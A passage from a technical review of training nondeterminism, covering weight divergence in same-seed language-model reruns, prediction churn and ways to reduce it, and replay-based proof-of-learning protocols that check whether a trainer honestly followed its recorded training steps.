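| 69,369 | 100% | 1.34 | 94.4% |

Almost all of the separation happened in the first 4% of training. At a growth rate of 0.09 per step, the distance would have gone from 0.019 to 1.22 in fewer than 50 steps, so the runs could have been nearly as far apart as they would ever get by about step 150. They could also have taken until step 2,500, since there are no measurements in between. Measurements of the 150-million-weight model narrow this range a little. Two same-seed runs were already 1.12 apart at step 1,250, while runs with different seeds were 1.41 apart.

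The finished rerun's weights had a cosine similarity of 0.110 with the original model's, compared with 0.0004 for two models trained from different seeds. For weight vectors of equal length, a cosine of 0.110 corresponds to a distance of $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.110} \approx 1.33$ times that length. If each vector is the sum of a shared part and an unrelated remainder, the shared part makes up about 11% of the squared length. This part may remain from the common starting weights or from the direction the runs took before they separated.

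The second rerun confirmed the result. It used the same type of GPU and the same libraries as the first rerun, but ended 1.32 from it and 1.34 from the original. This match therefore made almost no difference to the final distance. The type of GPU may still matter to a verifier, because the distance had saturated by the end of training and a larger error at each step would hardly have increased it. The 100-step comparison would have been more sensitive, but it used only one type of GPU.

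The reruns were as good as the original by the usual measures. Their final losses on held-out text were 2.649 and 2.652. The three models Ai2 had trained on the same dataset averaged 2.655, and losses typically vary by about 0.0125 between seeds.

The models then go through the same further training, which among other things teaches them to decline harmful requests. Afterwards, their refusal behaviour correlates at 0.844 between same-seed reruns, 0.814 between runs with different seeds, and 0.985 between copies of one run.

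### A tolerance that honest reruns failed

Chang and colleagues also had trouble choosing a tolerance. Before repeating the large model, they repeated Ai2's 150-million-weight model and compared the repeat with the original on eleven collections of text. They had decided beforehand that the perplexity on every collection should stay within 1% of Ai2's logged value at every evaluation. They had meant to base the tolerance on the variation between repeated evaluations of one checkpoint, but Ai2 had not evaluated any checkpoint twice, so they used 1% instead.

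The rerun failed to stay within the 1% limit. The largest difference from Ai2's model was 4.7%, on one collection at step 10,000, and 2.0% at the end. Under their own rule, the researchers had to stop and find the reason, so they trained a second copy for 7,500 steps on their own machines with the same seed, code and settings. Between steps 1,250 and 7,500, the largest difference between their two copies ranged from 2.6% to 15.6%, depending on the step, while the first copy had stayed within 4.5% of Ai2's model over the same steps. They concluded that the 1% limit was tighter than the noise. They acknowledge that they reached this conclusion only after seeing the results, but the exact match in starting weights and data order supports it.

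### Fine-tuning from a shared model

The same team also repeated fine-tuning runs. They fine-tuned their models in two stages, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The seed sets only the order of the examples. They repeated parts of Ai2's fine-tuning of another billion-weight model, OLMo 2, too. The distances in this table are plain Euclidean, so they are not comparable with the relative distances above.

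| What they repeated | Distance with the same seed | Distance with a different seed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages, same settings | 6.40 | 34.3 | 19% |
| Both stages, different division of work among the GPUs | 8.97 on average | 34.6 | 26% |
| First stage of OLMo 2, compared with Ai2's result | 15.6 | 47.9 | 33% |
| Second stage of OLMo 2, same settings | 1.67 | about 3.05 | 55% |
| Second stage of OLMo 2 from Ai2's intermediate model, compared with Ai2's result | 1.72 | about 3.05 | 56% |

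Rounding noise had much less effect in these fine-tuning runs than in pretraining, where same-seed runs ended 94% as far apart as runs with different seeds. This may be partly because fine-tuning uses a low learning rate and starts from a trained network, which often reduced divergence in Kwok and colleagues' experiments too. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because a new seed changes only the data order in fine-tuning but also changes the starting weights in pretraining.

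The last two rows are encouraging for anyone who wants to check a training stage. Starting from Ai2's intermediate model, Chang and colleagues ended at a weight distance of 1.72 from Ai2's published result, hardly more than the 1.67 between two of their own runs. Earlier in the project, they had started from the wrong weights, because OLMo 2's documentation names a different version of the model from the one Ai2 fine-tuned. Their first-stage result was then 4,955 from Ai2's, over a hundred times the distance between two of their own runs with different seeds. Noise could not have produced a distance close to that, so the error was easy to detect.

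The second row also shows that a tolerance based on a single pair of runs from one model can be unsuitable for other models with the same design and training data. The new division of work kept the number formats but changed the order and grouping of the sums. Before adopting it, Chang and colleagues required a test run to end within 1.25 times the same-seed distance of 6.40. The test run passed narrowly, with a ratio of 1.249 to one of the two reference runs. They then trained twelve models under both arrangements, and only two of the twelve pairs were within the limit. The ratio depended on the pretrained starting model, averaging about 1.2 for one and 1.6 for another.

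Another software setting they tried probably introduced a consistent bias as well as noise. In a 50-step test, its loss was higher than that of the reference runs on 44 of 48 steps, whereas random rounding would raise the loss about as often as lower it. They rejected the setting because it exceeded their limit on the loss, and noticed the one-sided pattern only afterwards.

### What the reruns say about the cause

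A rerun that fixes only the seeds measures the noise that a real training program produces, at its real size and at every step. The one-bit experiments could not measure this noise because they used a single artificial change. However, a rerun alone does not separate the sources of noise, which all act together. Chang and colleagues suspect the backward pass of attention but did not isolate it. The reductions across their eight GPUs are another possible source.

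After the first step, the few tensors that still matched all belonged to normalization layers in the last blocks of the network. The backward pass starts at the output, so it reaches the last block's feed-forward weights before any attention operation. If attention's backward pass were the only source of noise, the gradients of those weights should have been identical, but the weights differed. Either another operation was also noisy, or something after the backward pass spread the difference to those weights. Gradient clipping can do this, because it rescales every gradient by a factor that depends on the combined length of all the gradients.

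The matching tensors may be identical only because of rounding. Normalization weights start at exactly 1, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are much further apart than near the small values of most other weights. A tiny difference in the update can therefore vanish when the computer rounds the result to store it.

A direct test would take little compute, because the difference appears after one step. One could switch a single operation to its deterministic version, repeat the first step several times, and check whether the weights still differ. Shanmugavelu and colleagues did the reverse in their small network, making every operation deterministic except one. For a model of this size, the test would show whether a verifier could remove most of the noise by replacing one kernel or would have to control the whole program.

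## How differently the resulting models predict

The language models that Chang and colleagues retrained ended far apart in their weights but had almost the same loss. Neither measurement is enough to tell whether two networks would answer a particular question the same way, because very different weights can produce nearly all the same answers, and two equally accurate networks can still disagree on many examples.

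### Equal accuracy, different answers

Suppose two models each classify 900 of 1,000 test examples correctly. If they get the same 100 examples wrong and give the same wrong answer each time, their churn is 0%. If they never get the same example wrong, they disagree on 200 examples, and their churn is 20%. Churn can also fall anywhere in between. With more than two classes, for example, the models can get the same 100 examples wrong but disagree on all of them by giving different wrong answers.

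Real networks fall well inside this range. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 ten times with different seeds. Accuracy averaged 94.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, and churn averaged 5.7%. On average, a second run disagreed with the first on 2.6% of the images the first classified correctly and on 53.8% of those it got wrong.

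Of the 10,000 test images, each run correctly classifies about 246 that the other gets wrong. On roughly 80 more, both runs are wrong but predict different classes. The gains and losses cancel, so the two accuracies are nearly equal and don't show how often the runs disagree.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also compared the full set of probabilities that each network assigned, to test whether near-ties between two answers caused most of this churn. They divided each network's probabilities by its largest one, added up the absolute differences between the two networks and halved the total. On ImageNet this measure came to 35%, compared with 15.2% for ordinary churn, so the probabilities differed substantially between runs.

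### Why engineers measure churn

The term dates to 2016, when Cormier and colleagues used it for successive versions of a product. Users and other software have to adjust to every changed answer, even if the changes don't improve accuracy.

Churn also makes it more expensive to confirm that a new version is better. Engineers can do this by paying people to label only the examples on which the two versions disagree. If accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, churn can be anywhere from 1% to 19%. At 1%, the new version is right on all of these examples, and ten labels are enough. At 19%, it is right on only 10 of every 19, and the engineers need almost 1,000 labels.

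Small differences between models can also grow after training. *Smooth Activations and Reproducibility in Deep Networks* (Shamir, Lin and Coviello, 2020) describes a model that predicts which online advertisements people will click. Its predictions affect which advertisements people see, and their clicks become the next training data. Two models that start out almost the same therefore end up with different training data, which makes them differ more.

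*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) describes the fairness concern that decisions about people become arbitrary if equally good models would decide the same case differently.

### The argument that the variation is mostly harmless

Jordan argues in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* that some runs score higher than others mostly because the test set is finite, and hardly at all because they produced better networks. He trained a nine-layer network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, for 64 epochs each. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points in test accuracy. But when he split the 10,000 test images into two halves, the quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

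Mistakes on different images were also nearly independent across runs. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two events were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and the measured share was 21.83%. Jordan also simulated test accuracy by drawing each image's result independently, using the measured probability that a run classifies that image correctly. The simulated accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, compared with 0.149 in the real runs.

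Subtracting the variance due to coin flips gives an estimated standard deviation of only 0.033 points for the networks' true accuracy, meaning their accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images.

Jordan traces the size of the spread to a property called *class-wise calibration*. If the runs are calibrated as a group, then among the test images that 30% to 40% of runs label as cats, 30% to 40% really are cats.

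With two classes, calibration leads to a simple formula. Consider the examples that a share $q$ of runs label as positive. Under calibration, a share $q$ of these examples are in fact positive. A randomly chosen run labels a negative example as positive with probability $q(1-q)$, and makes the opposite mistake with the same probability, so its error rate is $2q(1-q)$. Whether a run gets one such example right has a variance of $q(1-q)$, which is half the error rate. Averaging $n$ independent examples divides the variance by $n$:

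$$\text{variance of test accuracy} \approx \frac{\text{error rate}}{2n}$$

The exact version adds a term for real differences in quality between runs, which Jordan found to be small. For a model with 90% accuracy and 10,000 test examples, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.22 points. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks, made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way. It explained 99.6% of the differences in spread between tasks. For more than two classes, he could prove only a lower limit on the spread.

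The argument depends on training for long enough and on the learning rate. After four epochs, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.52 points, about 16 times the figure for 64 epochs. Doubling the learning rate from its best value raised the standard deviation of test-set accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but it increased the variance of true accuracy about fivefold.

### Where averages hide a difference

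Calibration implies that individual predictions vary between runs even when average accuracy barely does. Two random runs disagree about an example with probability $2q(1-q)$, which equals the error rate. Jiang and colleagues proved in 2021 that disagreement equals error for any number of classes, and Jordan gives a shorter proof. A calibrated procedure with 90% accuracy produces models that disagree on 10% of examples, halfway between the two extremes in the worked case.

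The 56-layer networks had nearly equal error rates and churn on CIFAR-100, at 26.7% and 26.8%. On ImageNet, Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured an error rate of 24.0% but churn of only 15.2%. The ImageNet runs agreed more often than they were right, so they were not calibrated as a group.

When a person's diagnosis depends on one prediction, the choice of run matters even if the runs make about the same number of mistakes overall. In Jordan's example, nearly two-thirds of the runs got the first image wrong, and only the seed determined which ones did.

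Churn can also be higher for some groups than for others, which an overall average would hide. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, studied small networks that predict properties of molecules and materials. They retrained each network on random resamples of its training set, so the data changed as well as the seed. In one dataset, 30% of the molecules were substrates of a particular liver enzyme. Predictions for these molecules changed in 25.1% of comparisons between two retrained networks, while predictions for the other molecules changed in 8.2%. On their three most imbalanced datasets, predictions for the rarer class were two to four times less stable.

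Jordan himself reports two exceptions to the claim that all runs are about equally good. One occurs when the test data differ from the training data. He trained an 18-layer network on ImageNet 1,000 times and estimated how much its true accuracy varied from run to run on several kinds of images.

| Test images | Standard deviation of true accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
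| ImageNet-V2, collected to resemble the original | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, made up of sketches | 0.257 |

The variation measured on sketches is large enough that a group of 50 runs would typically include two whose accuracies on sketches differ by more than a percentage point. This difference would not show up in their scores on ordinary photographs.

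The other exception is unstable fine-tuning. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one, whose test accuracy could differ by more than 15 points between runs.

Jordan's argument is convincing for average accuracy on familiar data after full training, but it doesn't address rare inputs, which a verifier may care about. Even the billion-weight reruns did not match perfectly in their refusals of harmful requests.

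### Language models trained from different seeds

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so counting changed answers discards most of the information. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full distributions using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, p') = \sum_s p(s) \ln \frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}$$

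Here $p(s)$ and $p'(s)$ are the probabilities that two models give to token $s$. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If one model gives two tokens 90% and 10% and the other gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.37.

They used five seeds for each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, of Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints. They averaged the divergence over 4,662 tokens of text at checkpoints up to step 128,000 and found four phases.

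| Steps | What the models do | KL divergence between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Give every token nearly the same probability | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | Learn how common each token is, ignoring context | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Begin to use context | Rises sharply |
| After 2,000 | Use longer context better | Falls slowly, and faster in larger models |

The smallest models' predictions never reconverged, and at the end of training they differed about as much as they had at the start. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn stable predictions.

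The loss fell throughout all four phases, including the third, when the models were becoming less alike. Each model was getting closer to the real statistics of the text, but in its own way, so a steadily falling loss does not show that two runs are staying similar.

Averages hide differences between tokens here too. By the end of training, the models agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the". On rare tokens they disagreed more than they had before training, when every model gave all tokens about the same probability. The study covered only English text, and the early training phases it describes overlap with the learning-rate warm-up, which may have affected their timing.

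Predictions slowly became more alike again after step 2,000, whereas the weight distances in the billion-weight reruns kept rising slightly until the end. Predictions may therefore become more alike while the weights do not, though no one has yet measured both in the same pair of runs at this scale.

Sometimes the seed affects whether training works at all. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained language models on text mixed with random tokens. Four runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights, with 15% random tokens, differed only in their seeds. The loss blew up in two runs and kept falling in the other two, although one of those had a brief spike. The researchers counted a run as blown up if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps.

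With clean text, none of the runs from the 20 seeds blew up at any model size. Depth made the problem worse. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion weights blew up in 15% of runs when only 5% of the tokens were random. In such a set-up, if one run has a smooth loss curve and another fails, a verifier can't treat that as proof that their data or settings differed.

Both studies varied the seed, which changes far more than rounding does. Their results are still useful for comparison because rounding noise can eventually separate two runs almost as much as a new seed, as it did in Summers and Dinneen's image networks. The difference between seeds is therefore a reasonable estimate of how far apart honest reruns of a full pretraining run may end, but it is probably much too high for a short segment or a fine-tuning run. Zhang and colleagues mention in a footnote that GPU noise may also contribute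 to the split between stable and failed runs, but they did not test it separately.

### Ways to reduce churn

Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove that two models can give different answers on an example only if the summed absolute difference between their probabilities exceeds the smaller of their confidences. A model's confidence here is the gap between its two highest probabilities. The result suggests reducing disagreement by making each model more confident or by bringing the models' probabilities closer together.

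To raise confidence, they added a penalty on *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many answers. To bring probabilities closer together, they used *co-distillation*, which trains two networks side by side, penalizes differences between their outputs, and keeps only one network. They compared this with ordinary distillation, which first trains an ensemble of two networks and then trains a third to imitate their average output. The table gives the churn between networks from different runs of each method.

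| Method | Training cost | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1× | 5.72% | 26.77% | 15.22% |
| Entropy penalty | 1× | 5.59% | 26.55% | 14.92% |
| Distillation from two networks | 3× | 4.47% | 18.86% | 12.92% |
| Earlier form of co-distillation | 2× | 5.14% | 19.55% | 11.62% |
| New form of co-distillation | 2× | 4.29% | 17.70% | 11.45% |
| New form plus entropy penalty | 2× | 4.21% | 17.09% | 11.05% |

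The combined method cut churn by 26% to 36% on these datasets and slightly improved accuracy on all three. These figures may be a little optimistic, because the researchers reported results for the penalty strengths that gave the lowest churn. The entropy penalty reduced churn very little on its own, and it made the networks overconfident. On ImageNet, it raised the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 3.7 to 6.2 points.

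Ordinary weight decay affected churn more than the entropy penalty did. Without weight decay, churn on CIFAR-10 was 8.4% instead of 5.7%, and accuracy was more than two percentage points lower. The difference in churn doesn't resolve the conflicting results on weight decay and loss barriers, since churn can fall simply because the networks make fewer mistakes.

**Smooth activations** address a possible cause of the separation. Shamir and colleagues blame much of the irreproducibility on the kink in ReLU. They argue that such kinks divide the weight space into many regions, each with its own optimum, and that small differences early in training determine which region a run gets locked into. Their replacement, SmeLU, joins the two straight pieces with a curve:

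$$y = \begin{cases} 0 & x \le -\beta \\ (x+\beta)^2/(4\beta) & -\beta \le x \le \beta \\ x & x \ge \beta \end{cases}$$

Suppose a unit's input is $-10^{-8}$ in one run and $+10^{-8}$ in another. With ReLU, the slopes are 0 and 1. With SmeLU and $\beta = 1$, the slopes differ by only $10^{-8}$, so the two runs receive nearly the same gradient.

Widening the curve in a smooth activation function usually makes predictions more reproducible but eventually reduces accuracy. Shamir and colleagues report that well-chosen smooth functions can give more reproducible and more accurate predictions than ReLU. They measure reproducibility by the average difference in predicted probability between models, which includes differences too small to change the predicted answer.

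According to *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations* (2022), the benefit of smooth activations does not carry over to models with very different starting weights or too much shuffling of the training examples. A same-seed rerun has neither, so smooth activations may work well there. But many language models already use smooth functions such as GELU, so they have less to gain.

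Ensembles average the outputs of several networks, which cancels part of the variation between them. Test-time augmentation takes less compute. It averages one network's outputs on several altered copies of an input, such as a photograph and its mirror image. This reduces sensitivity to details of the input, but it can't remove a difference between two runs that affects all the copies in the same way.

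Prastalo and Jablonka made the most recent comparison, on nine chemistry datasets. They resampled the training data for every run, so their results include variation that rerunning on the same data would not produce. Two retrained networks differed by 1.3 to 4.2 points in accuracy on average but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of test examples.

*Bagging*, which trains each of five networks on its own resample, cut this churn by 40% to 54% on every dataset without lowering accuracy. Three other methods did not reliably reduce it. The first was an ensemble of five networks trained on the same resample, and the second was averaging the weights over the later part of training. The third was *Monte Carlo dropout*, which switches off random units and averages 20 predictions from one network. These three methods changed churn by between −22% and +13%, depending on the dataset.

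Averaging seems to reduce only the variation it averages over. An ensemble trained on one resample still reflects all the peculiarities of that resample. Reruns on identical data differ in rounding and perhaps in seeds, so ordinary ensembles may reduce churn between reruns despite their weak results here.

Prastalo and Jablonka also propose training two networks on different resamples while penalizing disagreement between them. This used the same compute as bagging with two networks and reduced churn by a further 45% in the median dataset, though accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average. A penalty strength that worked for their small networks lowered a pretrained image network's accuracy by 26 points, and a weaker penalty avoided the loss.

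### What a verifier can learn from predictions

A verifier can measure churn without labels by running the recorded model and the replayed one on the same inputs. Comparing their accuracy requires labels, but Jordan's formula gives a rough tolerance for the difference. For a calibrated two-class model with 90% accuracy on 10,000 examples, it predicts that the difference in accuracy between two runs that differ only by noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 percentage points. A gap of one point would be good evidence that something other than noise had changed, provided training had been long enough and the test data resembled the training data.

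Passing such a test is much weaker evidence. A run from a different seed would have about the same accuracy, and after long training its churn against the recorded model might be barely higher than an honest rerun's, so passing would not show that the trainer had followed the recorded steps. Extra training data that affected only a few unusual inputs could also leave the results on an ordinary test set almost unchanged.

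Comparing more than the final answers makes the test more sensitive. Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, use the *logit gap*, the difference between a two-class network's scores for the two answers before it converts them into probabilities. They compare one run's distribution of this gap over a test set with the average distribution over many runs. Their summary number is roughly the share of test examples to discount before the two distributions match. They found it more informative than accuracy or churn alone. But two models could have the same distribution of gaps and still disagree about individual examples.

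Even a close match on every example would not show that the trainer had followed the recorded steps. A dishonest trainer can take a network with a different history and train it to imitate the recorded model's outputs, the same technique engineers use to reduce churn between versions. The imitation could agree with the recorded model more closely than an honest rerun does. To check the steps, a verifier has to compare the weights at intermediate checkpoints, over segments short enough that rounding noise has not yet driven honest runs far apart.

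## How far replayed segments land from the recorded checkpoint

A verifier who replays one segment starts from the trainer's own checkpoint, so honest runs can diverge only over the length of that segment. Three groups have measured the difference between the runs at the end of the segment. Each group divides that difference by a different quantity, and the choice of quantity can make the same error look negligible or alarming.

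### What the trainer records and what the verifier replays

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning for owners who need to prove they trained a disputed model, and for clients who outsource training to workers they don't trust. The trainer's record contains a checkpoint every $k$ steps, the batches and settings used, and a digital fingerprint of the examples in each batch. The fingerprints stop the trainer from inventing data afterwards to make a false record look right. The trainer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs it and publishes it with a date, so nobody else can copy it and claim to have had it first.

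The verifier works through the record in three stages:

1. Check the starting weights. If the trainer claims to have started from random weights, a statistical test compares each layer with the claimed random distribution. If the run started from an existing model, that model needs a record of its own.
2. Within each epoch, measure the distance between each checkpoint and the next, and pick the $Q$ segments in which the weights moved furthest.
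3. Check the fingerprints of the data for these segments and replay them. If any segment ends further than the tolerance $\delta$ from the trainer's next checkpoint, the whole record fails.

The test of the starting weights is quite sensitive. It rejected the weights of a 20-layer image network after about seven training steps and the weights of a 50-layer network after one.

The verifier picks the largest movements because a forged record is likely to contain a jump. Jia and colleagues forged one by joining a short honest run from random weights to one honest epoch of fine-tuning on a finished network that the forger had supposedly stolen. At the join, the weights jumped about as far as the distance between two unrelated networks, and much further than in any honest step. Checking the largest step in each epoch finds this jump, whereas checking one random step per epoch would have only a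 1 in 390 chance of finding it. A forger who knows $Q$ can get around this by adding $Q$ genuine steps per epoch with a very large learning rate, so the researchers suggest checking some random segments as well.

The verifier mostly replays segments in which the weights move a long way, so even an honest trainer's error on those segments may be larger than the average over all segments.

### Reproduction error and the reference distance

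Write $\theta_{t+k}$ for the trainer's recorded weights at the end of a segment and $\theta'_{t+k}$ for the verifier's replayed weights. The reproduction error is the distance between them:

$$r(t) = \lVert \theta'_{t+k} - \theta_{t+k} \rVert$$

To judge whether this is large, Jia and colleagues train two networks with the same design and data but different starting weights and batch orders. The average distance between such finished networks is the *reference distance* $D_{\text{ref}}$, which is how far apart two people's models would be if neither had seen the other's. The protocol requires

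$$\max_t\, r(t) \ll D_{\text{ref}}$$

so that a tolerance can lie between the two. The normalized error is the left side divided by the right. It is 0 for a perfect replay and about 1 for a replay that ends as far away as an unrelated network.

The main measurements come from ResNet-20, the 20-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps in all. The researchers replayed each step separately and also replayed the whole run as one segment, from the same starting weights with the same batches. The last three columns give normalized errors.

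| Measure of distance | $D_{\text{ref}}$ | One step | Full run | Full run, deterministic settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 71.4 | 0.001 | 0.955 | 0.569 |
| Sum of absolute differences | 27,205 | 0.001 | 0.974 | 0.582 |
| Largest difference in any weight | 2.68 | 0.001 | 0.769 | 0.307 |
| One minus the cosine | 0.83 | 0.000 | 0.914 | 0.460 |

Replaying the whole run produced a network whose Euclidean distance from the original was 95.5% of an unrelated network's. Chang and colleagues found almost the same share, 94%, when they repeated the pretraining of a language model.

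For segments of one epoch, Jia and colleagues report an error well below 1. It was also lower than the error of the full run with deterministic settings, which puts it under about 0.57. They point out that trainers often save a checkpoint every epoch anyway, in which case the record takes no extra storage. But when each epoch has only one segment, a verifier who checks the largest segment in every epoch has to repeat the entire run.

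Part of the one-step error may come from how the trainer saves the weights. Jia and colleagues halve the storage by rounding 32-bit weights to 16 bits and report that this adds very little error. Based on the table, ResNet-20's final weight vector has a norm of about 55. Rounding a vector of that size to FP16 typically moves it by about 0.01, compared with 0.07 for the one-step error of 0.001 when converted to the same units. The verifier also starts from the rounded weights, while the trainer continued from the unrounded ones, so this difference passes through every step of the segment like any other error.

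### Settings that changed the error

Deterministic settings cut the error of the full ResNet-20 replay by about 40% but made no difference for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Jia and colleagues think the main source of noise in ResNet-50 was an operation that PyTorch's settings did not cover.

The ResNet-20 result is odd for two reasons. In the one-bit experiments, even a tiny difference grew to nearly its full effect, so any noise that the settings missed should have pushed the error back towards 0.95. The settings also lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, which changing only the order of additions should not do.

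The table contains another sign that these networks trained differently. If all weight vectors have the same length, the normalized Euclidean error equals the square root of the normalized cosine error. This holds for the ordinary full run, where $\sqrt{0.914} = 0.956$. For the deterministic run, $\sqrt{0.460}$ is 0.68, but the Euclidean error is 0.569. The two would agree if the deterministic networks' weight vectors were about 16% shorter. Some of the reduction in error may therefore reflect smaller weights rather than less noise.

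**The learning rate** had little effect on the error in 12-step segments at the lower rates tested, but the error rose sharply at a very high rate of 1. Jia and colleagues suggest that training is unstable at 1, so a tiny difference leads to distinct weights after a few steps. This fits the linear theory, in which a higher learning rate lowers the curvature at which separations start to grow. The error should also increase somewhat at lower rates, because the learning rate multiplies any error in the gradient, but the increase may be too small to notice next to $D_{\text{ref}}$.

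The protocol is meant to work even when the trainer and verifier use **different hardware**, and Jia and colleagues state that the tolerance depends on the hardware. However, their experiments don't compare different types of GPU, so they don't show how much the error grows in this case.

### Linear entropy does not mean linear error

Jia and colleagues prove that the *entropy* of training grows linearly with the number of steps, and they present the table as support for this theorem. Entropy measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many different paths training could take. If the noise at each step can lead to any of ten slightly different results, two steps allow a hundred paths and three allow a thousand, so the logarithm rises by the same amount with each step.

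But the number of paths doesn't determine how far apart they are. If each step shrinks existing separations, the number of possible paths still multiplies, but the distance between them levels off. The theorem also holds if each step stretches separations and the distance grows rapidly, so we can't use it to tell whether the error grows linearly, exponentially or not at all.

The measurements themselves narrow this down. If every step added an error of 0.001 in the same direction, the normalized error would pass 1 after 1,000 steps and reach 78 by the end of the run. It actually ended at 0.955, so it must have levelled off. If the errors were independent and nothing amplified them, they would add up to only

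$$0.001 \times \sqrt{78{,}000} \approx 0.28$$

or about 0.42 if the true one-step error was 0.0015, the largest value that rounds to 0.001. Even this is generous, because 0.001 is the largest error of any step and most steps would add less. Training must therefore have amplified the errors, unless many of them pointed the same way.

These numbers are consistent with rapid growth followed by saturation, which Chang and colleagues also saw over the first few thousand steps of training their language model. But Jia and colleagues' figures don't show the growth rate in between, which probably changes during training. The maximum for one-step segments could come from any of 78,000 steps, while the full run is a single segment that includes the sensitive beginning.

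### Fifty-step segments and their own movement

Another option is to compare the error with how far the weights moved during the segment, which is how Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) define reproducibility in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They treat replay as the ground truth for a suspicious segment but consider it too computationally intensive to use on more than a few, so they combine it with checks that take less computation and cover every segment.

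Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measured this kind of error in three small networks with roughly 100,000 to 500,000 weights. The networks were a fully connected classifier for particle-physics data, a convolutional network that distinguishes cats from dogs, and an autoencoder that learns to reproduce the handwritten digits it takes as input. They trained all three for 25 epochs with Adam and batches of 128 examples.

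The trainer divides the run into segments of 50 steps. For each segment, the record holds the starting weights, Adam's running averages, the state of the data augmentation, the list of batches and the final weights. The verifier draws ten segments at random, replays them and computes

$$e = \frac{\lVert \theta'_{t+50} - \theta_{t+50} \rVert}{\lVert \theta'_{t+50} - \theta_t \rVert}$$

The denominator is the distance the *verifier's* replay travels from the start of the segment, so a dishonest trainer can't reduce the ratio by recording an end point far from the start. If the trainer skips the segment and records the same weights at both ends, the numerator and denominator are equal and $e$ is exactly 1.

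To set the tolerance, the verifier trains a network of the same design, replays segments of the training run, and multiplies the largest error by ten. The tolerance is this result or $10^{-4}$, whichever is larger. Without this minimum, a verifier whose own segments all matched exactly would have a tolerance of zero.

For the convolutional network, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the verifier's run. The largest honest errors must therefore have ranged from 0.005 to 0.084 of the segment's movement. Nguyen and colleagues attribute these errors to GPU convolutions, whose results are not always bit-for-bit identical. Neither of the other two designs had an honest run rejected.

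Even with the tenfold margin, about 3% of honest convolutional runs (around four of 135) failed the replay check. The verifier checked ten segments per run, so a failure rate of 0.3% per segment would produce this result. In each failed run, at least one honest segment had an error more than ten times the largest the verifier had measured while setting the tolerance.

The wide range of tolerances helps explain this. One verifier's honest segments had errors as large as 0.084, and another verifier, with a tolerance of 0.05, would have rejected errors that large. The two verifiers may have been training networks of different sizes, so they may not be directly comparable. But when Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment at one size with newly trained verifier networks, the three replay failures at that size disappeared. The trainers' runs used the same seeds as before, so the failures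 probably came from calibration runs in which the errors happened to be small.

One forger stopped training partway through a segment, after computing 35 of its 50 steps, and recorded no movement after that. If the weights moved in a straight line, the missing 15 steps would account for 30% of the distance and $e$ would be 0.30. If they moved in a random walk, in which distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, $e$ would be $\sqrt{15/50} \approx 0.55$. The measured error was 0.58, and the segment passed because that verifier's tolerance was 0.65. One segment is weak evidence, but it suggests that much of the movement within 50 steps is back and forth, which would make the net movement in the denominator of $e$ much shorter than the path the weights took.

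### Comparing gradients across ten types of GPU

Companies that fine-tune models for others may use very different hardware from whoever checks the work. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much honest results differ across ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. They fine-tuned two language models (Qwen3-4B and the older BERT-large), an image classifier (ResNet-152) and an image generator (Stable Diffusion). They tested checkpoint intervals, which they call *strides*, from 1 to 4,000 steps.

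Su and colleagues compare gradients instead of weights. After replaying a segment, the verifier uses its own machine to compute the gradient on one further batch twice, once with the replayed weights and once with the recorded weights. When the two sets of weights are close, the gradient difference is approximately the batch's Hessian times the weight difference, so weight differences in sharply curved directions affect it much more than those in flat directions. Noise from honest replay that accumulates in flat directions has little effect on the result, but the check also misses dishonest changes that barely affect the gradient on the chosen batch. Su and colleagues therefore claim to detect only deviations that are visible in the gradient.

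The limits for acceptable differences come from honest runs. Each trainable weight contributes its largest gradient difference across all calibration segments and GPUs, and the limits are 23 percentiles of these values, from the 1st to the 100th. A replayed segment passes if its own differences are within the limit at every percentile. Absolute differences and differences relative to the size of the gradient have separate limits. The limits combine all the GPUs, so they don't show whether the AMD chip's results differed more than those of the NVIDIA chips.

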